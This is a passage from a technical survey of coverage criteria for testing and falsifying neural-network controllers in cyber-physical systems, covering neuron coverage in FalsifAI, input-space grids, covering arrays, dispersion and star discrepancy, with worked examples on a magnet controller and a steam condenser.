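Instant coverage applies the DeepXplore measure at every moment of a run. The top-*k* version ranks neurons within their layer instead of using a fixed threshold. The timed versions require the condition to hold continuously for Δ seconds. The differential criteria require a neuron's output to rise or fall by more than *h* within Δ seconds, while the monotonic criteria require it to keep rising, or keep falling, for Δ seconds, by any amount. Each score is the share of neurons that meet the criterion in at least one run.

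Lyu and colleagues suggest that a neuron that stays active may contribute to a command that the controller holds for a while, and that a fast change in activity may belong to a command that the controller needs only briefly.

The invented outputs below come from a layer of four neurons, sampled every half second.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
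| Neuron A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Neuron D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *h* = 0.5, *k* = 1 and Δ = 1 second, which spans three successive samples, this single run gives the following scores.

| Criterion | Covered neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | A, B | 50% |
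| Instant top-1 | A, B, C | 75% |
| Timed | B | 25% |
| Timed top-1 | C | 25% |
| Positive differential | A | 25% |
| Negative differential | A, B | 50% |
| Monotonic increase | A, C | 50% |
| Monotonic decrease | A, C | 50% |

Neuron B stays above the threshold for two seconds, so it has timed coverage, but it misses timed top-1 coverage because A overtakes it at 1.0 seconds. C never comes near the threshold, but it has the highest activation in the layer for the last second, after the other neurons' activations have dropped. Reordering the eight columns would not change the two instant scores but could change the other six.

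A neuron with timed coverage also has instant coverage at the same threshold. If outputs can't be negative, as with ReLUs, positive differential coverage implies instant coverage at that threshold too, because an output that rises by more than *h* must end above *h*. The monotonic criteria imply neither, as C shows.

### Choosing the thresholds

All eight scores depend on settings the tester must choose. Lyu and colleagues recommend recording the outputs of all neurons over a set of runs and choosing *h* from the observed range. They tried values at 0%, 5% and 10% of that range. For Δ they tried 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds, because their systems change behaviour within about a second. For *k* they tried values from 1 to 5 in layers of 5 to 15 neurons, since nearly every neuron would count as active with a large *k*.

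With ReLU neurons, the tester can also change most of the scores without changing the controller's commands. Doubling neuron C's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect. C now peaks at 0.8, and instant coverage rises from 50% to 75%. Only the two monotonic criteria are unaffected. A tester could divide each neuron's output by its largest value in some reference runs, but then the score would depend on which runs were chosen.

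The magnet's controller computes the current by dividing by the learned term *g*, so when *g* is close to zero, a small error in *f* produces a very large change in current. None of the patterns describes this weakness. It can occur without any neuron being unusually active, so a tester would do better to record *g* itself.

### FalsifAI's two loops

FalsifAI puts a second loop around the ordinary falsification search, which can get stuck near local optima. Lyu, in *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the outer loop as exploration and the inner one as exploitation. The procedure goes roughly like this:

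1. The outer loop proposes an external signal. The simulator runs it, and the tool records the robustness and the output of every neuron.
2. If the run covers a neuron that no earlier run covered, its signal gets priority as a starting point.
3. The inner loop looks for a violation close to that starting point by hill climbing. It tries nearby signals and moves towards lower robustness.
4. A negative robustness value ends the search. Otherwise the outer loop goes on proposing signals until the budget runs out.

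Suppose the magnet's robustness has a local minimum of 0.02 around small upward jumps of the reference, but violations occur only after the reference drops from 3 to 1. A search guided only by robustness may get stuck at that minimum. A signal that drops from 2.5 to 1.2 might have a robustness of 0.04, which looks worse, but it activates some previously inactive neurons. FalsifAI would therefore start a local search from that signal, which might reach the violation.

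The argument only requires the outer loop to supply starting points that differ in ways that affect the controller, so covered neurons don't have to be related to faults. The outer loop could also choose these points using other measures of difference, such as which parts of the input space the tests have visited.

Neuron coverage also provides limited guidance when the controller is small. A network with three layers of 15 neurons, a typical size in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, has 45 coverage units per criterion. At most 45 signals can raise the score, however large the budget, and in practice far fewer will, because the first run covers many neurons. After that, the score no longer helps the outer loop choose between signals. By comparison, dividing each of the magnet's three reference values into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells to visit. A stricter threshold makes the neuron score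 rise more slowly, but it also makes more neurons impossible for any test to cover.

### Did watching the neurons help?

Zhang and colleagues evaluated FalsifAI on a cruise control, a car engine's fuel control and a DC-to-DC power converter, with six requirements, 18 neural controllers and more than 12,000 runs. These controllers probably learned by imitation, while those of Song and colleagues learned by trial and error. The code that choshina published for *FalsifAI* includes training data for all three systems, as well as a model-predictive version of the cruise control and a PID version of the converter.

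The comparison included two established falsification tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, and a version of the search that Zhang and colleagues call Fal_Inp. Fal_Inp also explores before it exploits, but it measures coverage of the input space, not the network. Lyu reports success counts out of 30 trials on six cruise-control networks. FalsifAI clearly beat Breach and S-TaLiRo, and its results were "close to or better than" those of Fal_Inp.

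The second comparison, with Fal_Inp, tests whether neuron coverage is useful. Breach and S-TaLiRo don't reward exploration of either kind, so FalsifAI could have beaten them just by starting its local searches in more varied places. Fal_Inp does that too, and in their poster summarising *FalsifAI*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues concede that their tool is not always better than Fal_Inp. They also conclude that the eight criteria give better guidance than input-space coverage. Both statements can be true if neuron coverage helps on average but not on every controller. In that case the advantage is modest, and it depends on access to the network's internals.

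If two tools each succeed in about 70% of trials, a gap of up to six or seven successes out of 30 on one controller could plausibly be due to chance alone. Pooling results across 18 controllers and six requirements can reveal smaller differences if they point in the same direction. The evidence supports using FalsifAI over a plain robustness search on systems like these three, but it is much less clear that adding neuron coverage would help a tester who already spreads tests over the input space.

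### From covering neurons to blaming them

Lyu and colleagues used the same patterns to find the neuron at fault after a controller fails. They produced 3,504 faulty controllers by changing one to three weights in working ones. The systems were a cruise control, a fuel control, a water tank and a steam condenser, with networks of 15 to 60 neurons. For each neuron, they counted the failing and passing runs that contained a given pattern, using only the part of each failing run before the violation began.

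A formula borrowed from ordinary debugging then turns the counts into a suspicion score. The one that worked best, Tarantula, is

$$\frac{a_f/(a_f+n_f)}{a_f/(a_f+n_f)+a_p/(a_p+n_p)},$$

where *a* counts runs in which the neuron shows the pattern, *n* counts runs in which it doesn't, and the subscripts stand for failing and passing runs. A neuron that shows the pattern in 18 of 20 failing runs and 20 of 80 passing runs scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.25), or 0.78. A neuron that shows it in every run scores 0.5, which gives no reason to suspect it.

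Lyu and colleagues used 716 of the faulty controllers to choose the settings and the other 2,788 to compare the criteria. Their measure is roughly the share of faulty neurons that appear on the list of suspects, averaged as the list grows from one neuron to a fifth of the network. Picking neurons at random gives about 0.10. Positive differential activation averaged 0.21 over the twelve combinations of controller and requirement, instant activation 0.20 and timed top-*k* activation 0.17. Positive differential activation was the best criterion on seven of the twelve combinations.

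These results show that neuron activity in a closed loop carries some information about faults, which the classifier studies could not establish for controllers. They also suggest that accounting for time adds little, because instant activation, which ignores duration and order, was a close second.

The settings that worked best here would make poor coverage criteria. Positive differential activation did best with *h* at the bottom of the observed range. For ReLUs, whose lowest output is usually zero, any rise within 1.5 seconds then counts. Almost every neuron that ever activates would meet that condition in the first few runs, so coverage would soon be close to its maximum. Something similar may have happened on one of the steam condensers, where instant, positive differential and negative differential activation all scored 0.0997, slightly below random choice. One would expect identical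 scores if nearly all the neurons showed all three patterns in nearly every run.

Lyu and colleagues needed failing runs before they could look for faulty neurons, and they got them by keeping only controllers that failed between 10% and 90% of 100 randomly drawn tests. Their success in finding a faulty neuron after a failure therefore does not show that covering neurons beforehand makes a failure more likely.

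### The case against neuron coverage

Most direct tests of whether neuron coverage predicts fault detection use image classifiers, and the results from 2019 and 2020 are discouraging. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added a term that rewards more varied neuron activity to standard adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to an image that make a classifier err. The term raised coverage as intended, but the test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural and favoured certain output classes.

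Part of that result is unsurprising, because an optimiser with two goals will usually do less well on the first than if it had only that one. It is still strong evidence against the assumption that more coverage means a better test set, because if covering new neurons led to new errors, working towards one goal would have helped with the other.

Earlier studies may have looked more promising because their test generators searched for adversarial examples. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that these examples lie almost everywhere in the space that coverage criteria divide up. A generator that searches for them will therefore find errors whatever its coverage goal, and those errors are wrongly credited to coverage. The same doubt applies to Sun and colleagues' results on digit classifiers.

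Two other lines of work compare coverage with the quality of the network itself. *There Is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang et al., 2019) examined 100 networks with 25 measures and found that improving coverage didn't make the networks more robust. Robustness here means resistance to small changes in the input and is unrelated to the STL quantity. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao et al., 2020) found that coverage-driven test generation exposed defects less effectively than following the network's gradient. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi et al., 2022) repeated that study with a larger network and higher-resolution images and confirmed the finding.

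The robustness result is weaker evidence than it sounds. A test set with high coverage can find every fault in a fragile network, but the network stays just as fragile until someone repairs it. The comparison with gradients is more relevant to testing, but it does not carry over simply to the magnet, because a gradient shows how to change the network's input and the tester controls only the reference signal.

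In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) studied a case closer to controllers. They tracked neuron coverage in networks learning to drive an underpowered car up a hill, a standard exercise called Mountain Car, and asked whether it correlated with reward. They concluded that neuron coverage alone was not enough to judge such a network. One reason to expect this is that an agent that moves erratically visits many states and activates many neurons, while one that has mastered the task repeats an efficient route. However, the study was small and preliminary, and it compared coverage with reward during learning rather than with the faults that a test suite finds in a finished controller.

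### Replies and newer measures

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that neuron coverage correlates little with the quality of a test set. They attribute this to measuring each neuron separately, and propose measuring how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed, including how neurons vary together. In their experiments on images and text, this measure correlated with the diversity of the test set, and using it to guide the search for test inputs exposed more varied errors.

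A layer-wide measure has some appeal for controllers. If two neurons both exceed their thresholds in the tests but never at the same moment, such a measure could register the missing combination, while none of the eight time-aware criteria would. However, diversity is easier to demonstrate than fault detection, and a measure's correlation with diversity doesn't establish that it helps detect faults.

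In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) measured how different test images were from one another, using features from a separate, pre-trained network instead of the tested network's neurons. Their best diversity measure was better than coverage criteria at identifying test sets that reveal faults, and took less time to compute. This resembles the FalsifAI comparison, in which input-space coverage nearly matched neuron coverage.

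None of the negative studies from 2019 and 2020 tested the time-aware criteria, which Zhang and colleagues had not yet proposed. Controllers also fail differently from classifiers, because violating a requirement usually takes a sequence of poor commands, and tiny changes to a single input may do no harm. The findings on classifiers therefore don't refute time-aware coverage for controllers, but they do remove the reason many people had for trusting it, which was the analogy with code coverage.

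### Guiding a search and grading a test suite

FalsifAI uses coverage to guide its search for violations, which is worthwhile if the search finds more violations with coverage than without it on the same budget. Success in this role does not show that coverage also measures adequacy, that is, whether a suite has tested enough. That would require evidence that, among the suites a tester might stop with, those with higher coverage are more likely to have caught the faults.

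A coverage measure can be useless for judging the adequacy of finished test suites and still be a good guide for generating tests. If every suite reaches 100% neuron coverage after 50 simulations, the final score can't be used to tell which suite is better, but coverage may have pushed the search into varied regions during those simulations. A score might also rank finished suites well but be too coarse to help choose the next signal.

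Suite size confounds measurements of adequacy. Larger suites cover more neurons and find more faults, so coverage and fault detection will rise together even if coverage contributes nothing. A fair comparison requires many suites of the same size.

The benchmarks that Lyu and colleagues released would make such a comparison fairly easy. Each faulty controller comes with 100 randomly drawn tests, so a researcher could repeatedly draw small suites from them and check whether the suites with higher coverage more often contain a failing test. The suites would have to be very small. For a controller that fails 10 of its 100 tests, a random suite of 20 contains a failure about 90% of the time, which leaves little for coverage to predict. A suite of five contains one about 42% of the time, so a good coverage measure could predict much more. Faults that are harder to trigger would make a better experiment,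 because a tester rarely needs a coverage score to catch a controller that fails one test in ten.

Until someone runs this kind of experiment on controllers, a high neuron coverage score is a weak reason to stop testing. A low score is a little more useful, because if half the neurons stay inactive through a long test campaign, the tester has reason to try larger reference jumps or different initial conditions before concluding anything.

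### Controllers with memory

The networks discussed so far compute each command from their current inputs alone. A recurrent network also keeps an internal state, which it updates at every step, so the same reading can produce different commands depending on earlier inputs. The magnet's controller is an intermediate case because it takes recent history as an input, but that history comes from the recorded signals rather than an internal state.

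*DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) measures coverage of a recurrent network's stored state. It reduces the state to a few main directions of variation and cuts each direction into intervals, so three directions with ten intervals each would give 1,000 cells. Each cell becomes a state of an abstract machine, and each step of the network is a transition between cells or within one. Five coverage criteria count the machine's states and transitions, including states outside the region that the training data reached. This resembles the automaton coverage of Bartocci and colleagues, except that the automaton summarises the network instead of coming from the requirement.

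Huang, Sun and colleagues (2021) present TestRNN in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*. The tool tests long short-term memory networks, a common type of recurrent network that uses learned gates to control what it retains. Its three coverage measures track the size of internal values, their change from one step to the next, and patterns over a limited number of steps. In their experiments, TestRNN had advantages over DeepStellar, and they attribute these partly to TestRNN's finer treatment of time.

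Both tools take complete input sequences, such as a speech recording, that the tester can edit at any point. Testing a recurrent controller in a closed loop is harder because, to reach a chosen cell, the tester has to find an external signal that brings the plant and the network's memory into the right states at the same time.

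## Dividing the input space into regions

A tester chooses every test input but can't put the network into a chosen internal state. Input-space coverage measures how much of the input space the tests have explored. It needs no access to the network, and in the FalsifAI experiments it guided the search nearly as well as neuron coverage did. Counting regions of the input space requires describing each input signal by a fixed number of coordinates.

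### How a signal becomes a point

A signal lasting 40 seconds can take infinitely many shapes. To reduce it to a short list of numbers, the tester chooses control points (the moments at which the test sets a value), a range for each value, and an interpolation rule that fills in the signal between control points. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, write an input signal as

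$$u = (u_0,t_0)(u_1,t_1)\cdots(u_N,t_N),$$

where *u*ᵢ is the value at time *t*ᵢ, and leave the values in between to the simulator's interpolation. In the magnet's stricter format, the control points are at 0, 13.3 and 26.7 seconds, the range is 1 to 3, and the signal holds each value until the next control point.

The same numbers give different tests under different interpolation rules. If the signal holds each value until the next control point, the point (1, 3, 1) makes the reference jump by 2 units twice. With control points at 0, 20 and 40 seconds and straight lines between them, the same point makes the reference climb and then descend at 0.1 units per second. A good controller might follow that ramp without leaving the tolerance band, which would make the run a vacuous pass. Khandait and colleagues report that the tool Ψ-TaLiRo uses both kinds of rule, joining its control points with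 a smooth curve in the competition's freer format and holding the values constant in the stricter one.

The number of control points also limits what the tests can cover. The freer format lets the magnet's reference jump every three seconds, so a signal can have up to 13 segments. A suite that covers the whole three-segment cube contains no signal with more than two jumps.

### Counting cells

The simplest coverage measure splits each segment's range into *b* equal bins and counts how many cells of the resulting grid contain a test. With *k* segments, the grid has *b*ᵏ cells. For the magnet, 20 bins per segment, each 0.1 wide, give 20³ = 8,000 cells, so the competition's budget of 1,500 simulations can cover at most 18.75% of them.

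The steam condenser, another system in the competition, has a recurrent neural network controller. Its input is piecewise constant, with 20 segments and values between 3.99 and 4.01.

| System | Segments | Bins per segment | Cells | Most that 1,500 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 3 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| Magnet | 3 | 11 | 1,331 | 100% |
| Magnet | 3 | 20 | 8,000 | 18.75% |
| Magnet, freer format | 13 | 20 | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹²% |
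| Steam condenser | 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 0.14% |
| Steam condenser | 20 | 10 | 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵% |

At a thousand simulations per second, visiting every cell in the last row would take about three billion years. For the magnet, the score depends heavily on the number of bins. A well-spread suite of 1,500 tests covers 100% of the cells with 11 bins, but less than 19% with 20 bins, which give 8,000 cells. Random tests do slightly worse because some fall into the same cell. With 20 bins, 1,500 uniformly random tests would cover about 17% of the cells, and reaching 95% would take about 24,000 tests.

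Knowledge of the system can shrink the grid. The condenser's requirement limits the pressure only from second 30 to second 35. Khandait and colleagues describe ATheNA, a tool whose users add their own search goal. For the competition, the users found these goals by reverse-engineering each model. Their goal for the condenser was to make the steam flow vary as much as possible from second 29.5 onwards. That period involves only the last four segments, which have 10,000 cells at ten bins per segment. Ignoring the other 16 segments is risky, however, because a recurrent controller can carry their effects forward in its memory.

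### The assumption behind one test per cell

Counting a cell as covered after one test makes sense if the system treats all inputs in the cell alike. This is often a fair assumption for ordinary software. If a ticket program charges half price below the age of 12, one test with an eight-year-old is good evidence about a nine-year-old, because the program runs the same branch for both. The programmer also chose the boundary at 12, so the tester knows where to divide the inputs.

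Unlike the hand-written controller, which cut the current above 2.95, a neural controller has no list of cut-offs that a tester can use as cell borders. The inputs that cause a violation may form a thin, curved region that crosses many cells without filling any of them. Finer bins help, but halving their width multiplies the number of cells by 8 for the magnet and by about a million for the condenser.

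The competition results suggest how small a violating region can be. With the magnet's tolerance factor loosened to 0.04, uniform random testing in the freer format found no violation in ten trials of 1,500 simulations, while ForeSee found a violation in nine of its ten trials. If 0.02% of the random signals had violated the requirement, 15,000 draws would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Each cell of the 8,000-cell grid occupies 0.0125% of the cube. The comparison is rough, because the formats differ and ForeSee may have used different signal shapes from the random tester, but a region of that size could easily lie inside a cell whose only test passed.

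One can replace the assumption with a guarantee if the robustness doesn't change too quickly. Suppose that for any two test inputs *x* and *x*′,

$$|\rho(x)-\rho(x')| \le L \cdot \max_i |x_i-x'_i|.$$

Every point in a cell of width 0.1 is within 0.05 of the centre on each segment, so if a test at the centre has robustness above 0.05*L*, every input in the cell satisfies the requirement. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (2018) points out that sound estimates like this allow finitely many simulations to cover an infinite input space. For a margin of 0.025, as in the earlier worked example, *L* would have to be below 0.5. Finding a valid *L* for a neural controller requires a formal analysis of the network and the plant together. *L* could also be very large for the magnet, because its controller divides by a learned term that may come close to zero.

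Equal-sized cells aren't the only option. Part-X, for example, uses simulation results to decide which regions to split further.

### Test inputs and controller inputs

A controller's own commands shape most of what it reads, so even a perfect grid over the test inputs does not produce a grid over the controller's readings. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* about cars that steer by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The scans depend on where the car has driven, so a tester can't sample a realistic stream of them without running the simulation.

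Tests from different cells can therefore produce the same behaviour for much of their length. Suppose a tester runs one test at the centre of each of the magnet's 8,000 cells, always from the same initial condition. Twenty of these tests share each pair of values for the first two segments, so they are identical for the first 26.7 seconds. The 8,000 tests simulate 24,000 segments, but only 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 of them are new. The other 65% of the simulated time repeats earlier behaviour exactly.

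Full coverage can also leave large parts of the network's input range untested. If the controller tracks well, no choice of three references will produce a state in which the magnet rises quickly through 2.7 while the reference is 1.2. A knock to the equipment might produce that state, but the tests don't include knocks. After retraining, the same 8,000 tests may take the controller through different states, even though the coverage score stays the same.

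Measuring coverage of states instead brings back the problem of infeasible units, and Corso and colleagues warn that a tester who waits for such a score to approach 1 may never stop. For a neural controller, it seems sensible to report the share of input cells covered and the number of distinct states visited, without converting that number to a percentage.

### Every pair instead of every combination

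When there are too many cells to visit, the tester can ask for less. Combinatorial coverage requires the tests to include every combination of values for any *t* of the *k* factors, while the remaining factors may take any values. A covering array is a suite that achieves this with as few tests as possible. If each factor has *v* levels, the number of coverage units is

$$\binom{k}{t}\,v^t.$$

For the condenser, the factors are the 20 segments, each with ten levels. There are 190 pairs of segments and 100 value combinations per pair, or 19,000 units in total. One test covers 190 units, so a suite needs at least 100 tests. The minimum is somewhat higher, because a suite of exactly 100 would have to contain every combination exactly once, which is impossible with more than 11 factors of ten levels.

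| Factors combined (*t*) | Units | Tests needed, at least | Share that 1,500 random tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,000 | 100 | practically 100% |
| 3 | 1,140,000 | 1,000 | 78% |
| 4 | 48,450,000 | 10,000 | 14% |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | practically 0% |

As the last column shows, about 1,000 random tests would leave less than one pair uncovered on average, so pair coverage can't distinguish a careful suite of that size from a random one. It can still reveal that a falsifier has only tested variations of one scenario, since those tests would leave many pairs uncovered.

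Covering pairs of bins suits the magnet well. With three segments and 20 bins there are 1,200 pairs, and 400 tests can cover them all. If the bins are numbered from 0 to 19, the tests use every combination for the first two segments and set the third to the remainder when their sum is divided by 20. These tests visit only 5% of the cells, but they include every jump from one bin to another at both reference changes. If the magnet has settled before each jump, its earlier history should matter little, and testing combinations of three values should add little. The condenser's segments last only 1.75 seconds, so the effects of several changes can overlap and pairs are less likely to be enough.

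### Covering arrays for a car that learned to see

Tuncali and colleagues combined covering arrays with STL in Sim-ATAV, a framework for testing self-driving cars in simulation. In their test vehicle, a neural network called SqueezeDet finds cars and pedestrians in camera images, while conventional code plans the path, steers and brakes. The results therefore apply to a closed loop with learned perception, not to a neural controller in the narrower sense.

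They chose combinatorial testing because the network's errors depended on combinations of details. With a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers, the network detected both. When the car and trousers were both white, it missed the car. With a different model of car, also white, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian. A test plan that varied one factor at a time could easily have missed these errors.

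In one scenario, a pedestrian steps out in front of the vehicle from between parked cars. The team varied the vehicle's speed and position in its lane, the pedestrian's speed, the model of a parked car, and the colours of that car and of the pedestrian's clothes. They considered the first four factors the most critical, so they required all three-way combinations of those and all pairs for the rest, which took 195 tests. For each requirement, they then started simulated annealing from the passing tests with the lowest robustness and allowed 300 more simulations.

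| Requirement | Violations in the 195 tests | Further violations from the search |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle doesn't hit anything | 67 | 5 |
| The sensor detects a visible object in time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision follows soon after a sensor fault | 67 | 12 |

The covering array found most of the violations, but this doesn't show that it is the better method, because the search had the harder task of starting from tests that had passed. There was also no comparison with 195 random tests, which might have done as well in a scenario where a third of all tests fail. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable. The scenario leaves 1.4 seconds to impact when the pedestrian is directly ahead, and at the top speed of 30 metres per second the car would have to brake at about 10.7 metres per second squared to stop in time, more than most cars can manage.

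Combinatorial testing also depends on the uniform-behaviour assumption for continuous factors such as speed, because the array contains only a few values of each. Tuncali and colleagues had already proposed the two-stage method in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), and its second stage partly addresses this weakness by searching between those values. They cite evidence that combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90% of failures in real-world software. That figure comes from conventional programs, and there is no obvious reason it should hold for neural networks.

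### Gaps and clusters

Two other measures treat the tests as points and look at how they spread, without asking whether each one falls into a particular cell. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in the input space *X* that contains no test from the suite *V*:

$$\text{dispersion}(V)=\max_{x\in X}\ \min_{x_i\in V} d(x,x_i).$$

It gives the distance from the least-tested input to its nearest test, so lower values are better. Corso and colleagues note that it is hard to compute in many dimensions and can be overly conservative, since a single gap determines the result. A variant by Esposito and colleagues averages over a grid of *n* points with spacing δ, where *d*ⱼ is the distance from grid point *j* to the nearest test:

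$$C_{\text{disp}} = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{d_j}{\delta}\right).$$

Star discrepancy compares the share of tests in a box with the box's share of the volume. In the usual definition, every box *B* starts at the lowest corner of the input space, and the worst mismatch counts:

$$D^*(V)=\max_B\left|\frac{|V\cap B|}{|V|}-\frac{\text{vol}(B)}{\text{vol}(X)}\right|,\qquad C_{\text{star}}(V)=1-D^*(V).$$

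Suppose the reference is constant during each run, so that a test is a single number between 1 and 3. A clustered suite uses 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.1, and an evenly spaced one uses 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75.

| Measure | Clustered suite | Even suite |
|---|---|---|
| Cells covered, out of four | 75% | 100% |
| Dispersion (lower is better) | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Grid average, spacing 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Grid average, spacing 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
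| Star-discrepancy coverage | 0.50 | 0.88 |

For the clustered suite, the largest gap runs from 2.1 to the end of the range at 3. The worst box, from 1 to 1.5, covers 25% of the range but holds 75% of the tests. The clustered suite ranks higher on the grid average at the coarser spacing because each test in the even suite lies halfway between two grid points. A finer grid reverses the ranking, so a tester who reports this measure should also report the spacing.

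Star-discrepancy coverage measures how evenly the tests are spread, so adding tests can lower it. If a tester adds four runs between 1.08 and 1.11 to the even suite, coverage drops from 0.88 to 0.50. The measure is therefore a poor way to grade a falsification run, which is supposed to concentrate on regions where a violation seems likely, but it can still guide the exploratory part of a search.

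Both measures are limited by the number of dimensions. Let the distance between two inputs be their largest difference on any segment, as a fraction of that segment's range. A single test in the middle of the condenser's input space has a dispersion of 0.5. Cubes of half-width *r* around 1,500 tests can fill the space only if 1,500 · (2*r*)²⁰ ≥ 1, so *r* must be at least 0.347. Wherever the tester places the 1,500 tests, some input will differ from every test by more than a third of the range on at least one segment. *Coverage Explorer* (2023) presents exploring the entire state space as the way to avoid the local minima where falsifiers get stuck. Exploring the entire space is realistic in two or three dimensions, but it isn't literally possible in 20.

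### Star discrepancy in hybrid systems

Star discrepancy has its longest record in testing hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches, such as a thermostat that turns a heater on and off. Corso and colleagues trace this use to Nahhal and Dang in 2007 and to Dang and colleagues in 2008, who applied it to the system's states. Their generator, gRRT, extends the rapidly exploring random tree, a method from robot path planning. *Falsifying Oscillation Properties of Parametric Biological Models* (2013) uses it to look for violations in models of biological processes. Each node of the tree is a state, and each branch is an input that leads from one state to the next. The generator grows the tree as follows:

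1. Pick a target state, favouring boxes that contain fewer nodes than their volume warrants.
2. Find the existing node nearest to the target.
3. Simulate a short step from that node, with an input that moves the system towards the target.
4. Add the state that the system actually reaches, and repeat.

The tree grows only through simulation, so every node is a reachable state. This avoids part of the gap between test inputs and controller inputs, but the simulator must be able to restart from the middle of a run. With a recurrent controller, the simulator would also have to restore the network's memory.

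Tests chosen to cover states can miss violations that depend on the order in which states are visited. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) gives the example of a requirement that is violated only if an output rises to 6 and then falls below −6, or the reverse. If a search tree has already reached both values on separate branches, extending one branch back through covered states to reach the other value adds little coverage. The paper also reports that trees of this kind converged more slowly than methods that run complete simulations, and it proposes exploring whole output signals instead. The magnet's requirement also depends on order, because the same out-of-band position can occur in a quick recovery or in a violation.

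### Regions that mean something

A tester can also draw the borders where they matter to an engineer, for example at thresholds in the requirement. The competition's fuel-control benchmark, which has a conventional controller, limits the error in the air-fuel ratio after a sharp change of throttle. A sharp rise goes from below 8.8 to above 40 within 0.05 seconds, and a sharp fall does the opposite. These thresholds suggest low, middle and high regions for each throttle value.

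The throttle signal has ten five-second segments, and the requirement applies from second 11, so seven changes between segments can trigger it. Counting a rise and a fall at each change gives 14 coverage units. Two tests cover all of them if both alternate between low and high throttle, one starting low and the other starting high. If the throttle values are instead uniformly random between 0 and 61.2, about 53% of tests contain no trigger and pass vacuously. An equal-width grid would still count each of these tests as progress if the test reached a new cell.

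The link is less direct for the magnet, because its trigger depends on the position as well as the reference. But if the magnet has settled, a change of reference larger than the tolerance will put it outside the band. A tester could therefore classify each of the two changes of reference as a large rise, a large fall or neither, which gives nine regions. Unlike a cell such as "1.3 to 1.4, then 2.2 to 2.3, then 1.8 to 1.9", each region describes a situation that an engineer would recognise.

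Partitions can also follow the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a car, these might be speed bands, lighting and types of road user. An engineer who finds an uncovered region, such as "fast car, slow pedestrian, dusk", then knows which test to add. However, full coverage gives no information about rain if nobody listed it as a condition. Inputs within a region may also produce different behavior, as the white cars did in Tuncali and colleagues' tests.

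In complex environments, even listing the regions is hard. Elimelech and colleagues study a car whose neural controller steers along a track with obstacles. They describe an environment by its parameters, such as the width and curve of the track, and by its elements, which are obstacles with a position and a radius. The number of obstacles can vary, so the input space has no fixed number of dimensions and an ordinary grid doesn't fit. The order of the obstacles doesn't matter, so a grid that treats ten obstacles as a list would count each arrangement 10! times (about 3.6 million). Even without that duplication, if each obstacle can have one of 300 combinations of position and radius, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose ten different combinations.

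Their method changes one environment step by step, adding, removing or replacing obstacles, and uses a rapidly exploring random tree to decide which environment to change next. An obstacle has no effect until the lidar detects it, so the simulator can return to that moment and rerun only the rest of the drive. In their experiments, the method found violations with less simulation than the alternatives they tried. Obstacles that the car never detects also complicate any count of environments, because moving one creates a new environment without changing the controller's inputs.

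## Coverage of the behaviour the system produces

Many of the magnet's test inputs lead to almost the same behaviour, as do environments that differ only in an undetected obstacle. For example, two reference values 0.01 apart can lie in different input cells and still give nearly identical traces. Requirements limit what the system does, so several researchers count distinct outputs or visited states instead of distinct inputs.

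Varied inputs can also produce similar outputs. Suppose an integrator's output *y* starts at 0 and changes at a rate *u* that the tester sets between −1 and 1. In 30 seconds, *y* can reach any value from −30 to 30. But if the tester draws a new random *u* every second, the final value is a sum of 30 independent steps, and about 99.8% of tests end between −10 and 10. In *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, Gidon Ernst and Jiří Fejlek tested an integrator against the requirement that *y* stay below 25. Uniformly random inputs found no violation in ten runs of 20,000 simulations each, although holding *u* at 1 violates the requirement.

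### Ten features of every signal

A simple structural measure for Simulink models counts a line between blocks as covered once a signal passes along it. Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *Signal Feature Coverage and Testing for CPS Dataflow Models*, found this measure far too easy to satisfy. On average, 7.6 random tests covered more than 90% of the signals in their five models, and a single test covered every signal in a model of a car's transmission.

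Their alternative measures how much each signal, including the model's internal signals, varies from test to test. It uses ten numbers to describe each signal over a whole run.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
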